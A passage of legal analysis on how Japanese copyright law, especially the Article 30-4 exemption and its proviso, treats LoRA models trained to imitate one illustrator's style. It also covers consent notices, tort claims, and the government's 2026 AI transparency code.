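Illustrators were complaining before the subcommittee first met. In March 2023, the office of Taro Yamada, a member of Japan's upper house, compiled comments it had received about image generators. One person objected to training on pictures posted online without permission, and suspected that a model was learning a particular character's distinctive features from their own drawings. Another wrote that AI users put other people's pictures into a generator, produced new ones in seconds and posted them, and that this did creators enormous damage. This person added that tens of thousands of artists got nothing back from the commercial use of these tools. A third called the law in force since January 2019 vague and inadequate, and wanted new legislation to protect illustration as a culture. The comments are anonymous, and they don't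 show how many people agreed.

Complaints about LoRAs appear on atwiki, a Japanese host for volunteer-run wikis. One page carries the translated remarks of an unnamed person who had questioned Stability AI, OpenAI and Microsoft at hearings. This person reported receiving dozens of direct messages a day, mostly from beginner and intermediate illustrators, and said that a major worry was dubious businesses making money from LoRAs that copy a specific artist's style. Another atwiki page, by critics of generative AI, says illustrators typically complain that their own name works as a prompt, that someone is distributing a LoRA trained on their work on a model-sharing site, or that someone is selling pictures made with one. These sources are partisan or anecdotal, but they describe the practice that the subcommittee later singled out.

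Some creators were open to AI learning their style. In August 2022, the Japanese company Radius Five released a test version of mimic, a tool that learned an illustrator's style from uploaded drawings and made new pictures in it. Its terms let users upload only their own drawings, according to the May 2024 interim report of a Cabinet Office study group on AI and intellectual property. Alongside the worries of AI's opponents, the subcommittee recorded those of creators who work with AI, who feared public attacks, contempt from colleagues who thought they had made no effort, and having no copyright in what they made.

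### Cheap imitation

An illustrator may need years to develop a style that someone else with a home computer can now imitate without learning to draw. The subcommittee acknowledged this worry and replied that one creator's works may share expression as well as style.

This gives the illustrator an argument against Chiba, who wants the girl in the patched raincoat, but not against Baba, who wants the line and the colours and is the real subject of the complaint.

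### Lost work and the proviso

The economic argument is harder to answer. Suppose a publisher used to commission twelve book covers a year from the illustrator and now makes them with Baba's LoRA. The new covers have her style but none of the expression in her pictures. She has lost those commissions, and Baba had to copy her pictures to make the LoRA. She might argue that his copying unreasonably prejudiced her interests, so the proviso removes his exemption.

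The proviso requires a court to consider the type and purpose of the work and how someone used it. The subcommittee would ask whether the use competes with the copyright owner's market for the work or blocks a future way of selling it. It accepted that AI pictures might replace demand for a particular creator, but its main view was that the proviso does not cover this harm if the pictures share no creative expression with the training works. The proviso concerns the owner's interests in the copied work, and copyright gives nobody an exclusive interest in a style.

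Several members disagreed. They argued that the "interests" in the proviso need not be the same as the losses caused by infringement, so a court could consider them separately. On that reading, the proviso could apply when AI pictures take demand away from a particular creator or work, even if none of the pictures infringes copyright.

The main view is more consistent. If an imitator had learned the style by eye and taken the publisher's commissions, the illustrator would have no copyright claim. The minority reading would give her a claim against Baba because his method involves making a copy, and she could then use her control over copying to control a style that the Act does not protect.

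But the minority can answer that copying is what the Act regulates. And the proviso matters only when a trainer has no enjoyment purpose, because otherwise the exemption does not apply. If the proviso also requires the outputs to share an illustrator's expression, it will rarely help her, except perhaps against a trainer who did not intend the model to reproduce that expression.

The minority could also point to the standard example of unreasonable prejudice, in which a company sells a database organised for computer analysis and someone copies it for that purpose without paying. The company loses a sale regardless of what the copier's model later produces.

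That example doesn't fully fit the illustrator's case. The database company loses a sale of the thing that was copied, but the illustrator lost future work, because the publisher wanted new covers rather than her 40 existing pictures. The main view therefore seems the better reading of the statute, although it leaves her real loss without a remedy under the proviso.

Her case would be stronger if she already sold licences to train on the 40 pictures, because Baba's copying would then replace a sale of those same pictures. Even so, he could reply that her argument is circular, because she can lose a licence fee only if the law required him to get a licence. The subcommittee discussed lost sales of this kind only for databases, but it said in a footnote that databases are not necessarily the only case the proviso covers.

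One opposing opinion would have limited the proviso to databases made for analysis. Before the 2018 reform, the exemption excluded only those databases, and an upper house committee had resolved that uses exempt under the old law should stay exempt. If that opinion is right, the illustrator has no argument under the proviso, even with a licensing business.

### Consent and robots.txt

Many illustrators write "no AI training" on their profiles. The subcommittee thought that such an objection doesn't by itself stop the Article 30-4 exemption from applying, because exemptions exist to let people use works without the owner's permission.

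European law gives copyright owners more control. EU countries must allow text and data mining, but owners can opt out of commercial mining, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Research organisations mining for scientific purposes can ignore the opt-out.

In Japan such a notice matters only indirectly. The usual one is robots.txt, a small file listing the parts of a website that crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) are not supposed to visit. Site operators may use it and may also put pages behind a password. The subcommittee connected these measures to the database example in two steps.

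Suppose a newspaper displays its articles online and also sells access to a database of them, organised for analysis. Copying many articles from the public pages instead of paying for the database may fall under the proviso if the copied material includes the database's own creative expression, such as its selection or structure. The proviso can also apply before the database goes on sale. If the site blocks AI crawlers and its past sales or licences suggest that it plans to sell a database, getting around the block to collect the data may damage that future market. Some members rejected applying the proviso in this second case.

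The subcommittee's examples included *The New York Times* and the *Financial Times*, which block crawlers and sell licences. But when an illustrator posts on a social network, the network controls robots.txt. Forty pictures are also hardly the "large amount of information" in the subcommittee's example, and Baba can save all 40 by hand, without a crawler. A footnote also records the point that when the proviso protects a database, it doesn't therefore protect each work inside it. So the owner of an illustration site might have a claim even when the artists do not.

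In a consultation that ended in January 2026, one comment complained that many creators had closed or moved their social media accounts, or deleted posts, to keep their work out of training data. The comment called it deeply unreasonable that they had to do this on platforms meant for showing work.

### Payment, and the industry's case

The people who wrote to Yamada's office also wanted artists to be paid when their pictures were used for training. The subcommittee saw little theoretical basis for a compensation scheme in copyright law. Article 30-4 rests on the idea that these uses don't normally harm copyright owners, so there would be no harm to compensate. The subcommittee did think ways to encourage payment through the market deserved study.

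Technology companies largely welcomed the draft. In the 2024 consultation, the Japan Association of New Economy (2024), a business group, wanted Japan to make the fullest possible use of Article 30-4. It argued that AI developers need a continuing supply of good new work, and that creators and AI companies can benefit each other. It praised the draft for considering creators' worries and explaining the risks businesses should manage, and said it would make training data easier to collect and share. JEITA, the electronics industry's association, also supported keeping the existing law, but asked for a clearer statement of which kinds of AI the draft covered.

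The industry's argument is most convincing for general models, because a developer can't easily identify and ask the owners of billions of pictures, and each picture contributes very little. Baba, however, has 40 pictures by one person whose name he knows, and he chose them for what they contribute. Article 30-4 doesn't make the exemption depend on how hard it is to get permission, but this difference helps explain why illustrators find the same rule much harder to accept for a LoRA.

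In April 2026, three publishing associations were still arguing that commercial AI training should in principle be based on prior agreements with copyright owners.

### Claims outside copyright

Illustrators may have a claim in tort even if the proviso doesn't apply. According to the subcommittee, someone who generates large numbers of imitations could be liable if they intentionally or negligently harm another person's business or personal interests. The illustrator would also have to prove causation and the other conditions of such a claim.

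A 2011 Supreme Court judgment makes this difficult. The case was about the broadcast of a North Korean film that Japanese copyright law did not protect. The Court held that using an unprotected work is a tort only in special circumstances, such as when the use harms a legally protected interest other than the interest in exploiting the work. Otherwise tort law would grant the monopoly that the Copyright Act withheld.

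By the same logic, the illustrator probably can't sue Baba just because his pictures took her commissions. Her complaint would be that she had lost exclusive control of a style, but she never had that control. She would have a better claim if he sold the pictures as her new work, since that could mislead her customers and damage her business. If he published degrading pictures under her name, she could argue that he had harmed her reputation. In both cases the wrong would be what he told people about the pictures, and it would be much the same if he had drawn them by hand.

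The Cabinet Office study group took up style because people raised it in the public comments the group invited in October and November 2023. They also raised the protection of labour and voice, and none of the three was on the group's original list. Its interim report has a separate section on labour and style. The group's general view was that law, technology and contracts each have limits and have to be used together. It reviewed technical options including output filters and adding noise to images to disrupt training. Like the General Understanding, the interim report is not binding.

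Voice actors have since got further than illustrators. The government's 2026 intellectual property plan describes a problem very similar to single-creator training: people train a model only on one actor's voice or likeness and publish it without permission. The government promises guidelines on when an imitated voice infringes the right of publicity, which protects the commercial value of a person's identity. It may also amend the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. The plan's section on AI proposes nothing comparable for artistic style.

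One possible reason is that a voice identifies a person, and the law already protects identity to some degree. A drawing style can identify an illustrator to her fans just as reliably, but other people have always been free to draw in it. Any new right in style would have to restrict human artists too, unless lawmakers could justify applying it only to AI users.

### Talks, and a code on transparency

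Illustrators also objected that they can't see what a developer trained a model on. Without that information, they can't easily show that someone copied their pictures, let alone why. The government's main responses since 2024 have dealt with this problem rather than with the legal status of style.

In 2024, the agency and the economy ministry set up a network where copyright owners and AI companies could exchange views. By May 2025, its members included the Japan Cartoonists Association, an alliance of visual artists' copyright bodies and an association for anime and film culture, as well as Google, Adobe and the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. The network might lead to licences, but it cannot decide what people who train AI models may do with an illustrator's pictures. The 2026 plan adds trials in several creative fields of supplying data for payment, which could eventually let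 illustrators sell data to developers willing to pay.

The study group resumed meeting on 24 October 2025, after the interim report, and worked on a transparency code. The draft drew 2,161 comments, 99 of them from organisations, according to the minutes of an April 2026 hearing (Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）*, 2026). The publishers told the hearing that the lack of lawsuits didn't show that no one was harmed. They said many copyright owners had given up because a court case was too great a burden for one person.

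A group of 11 AI start-ups replied that existing court procedures for obtaining evidence were enough, and that businesses often can't list every page they collected. A developer typically gives a crawler the address of a newspaper's front page, and the crawler follows the links from there without keeping a convenient record. This objection is fair for a large model but weak for a LoRA trained on 40 hand-picked files.

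The government adopted the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency* on 25 August 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026) reported that the code asks AI businesses to publish an outline of their training data and methods. Under its "comply or explain" approach, a business that accepts the code either follows each principle or gives its reasons for not doing so. It should also say how it deals with robots.txt, avoid pirate sites and keep training logs for some time.

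The principle most useful to an illustrator lets someone who is in a legal dispute, or preparing for one, ask whether the training data included material from a specific web address. The business need only check information it can easily access, and it can withhold trade secrets. If Baba took the pictures from a fan's repost, a question about the illustrator's own site would get a truthful "no". A "yes" would help her prove copying, but it wouldn't show whether he wanted her expression or only her style.

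The code can apply to individuals who build a generative AI system and provide it to the public. A hobbyist who publishes a LoRA might fall under it, although it's unclear from the text whether a LoRA file counts as a system. The draft would have let people who release open-source software point to their licence instead of disclosing details. Copyright owners and businesses criticised that exception, and the final version dropped it, according to the minutes of the August meeting of the Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026).

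At that meeting, Ueno and Tamura, both members of the study group, questioned another exception. The code exempts systems that almost never produce protected expression, but only if they are specialised for one industry. Tamura suggested extending the exception to other systems, but officials refused because they feared creating a loophole. If the code does cover Baba, he can't get an exemption just by showing that his LoRA produces only style.

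An anonymous uploader can ignore the code because it isn't legally binding. The Cabinet Office will publish a list of the businesses that accept it but won't review what they disclose. Atsushi Okada, another member of the study group, questioned how many businesses would answer questions voluntarily when a lawsuit was close. Officials planned to start applying the code around autumn 2026 and said they would consider legislation if experience showed it was needed.

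Enforcement help may matter more to an illustrator who can already identify the trainer. In *Japan’s 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy*, Sekiguchi (2026) reports that the government is also working on stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights. These measures could make a claim against Chiba affordable, but they wouldn't give the illustrator a copyright claim against Baba.
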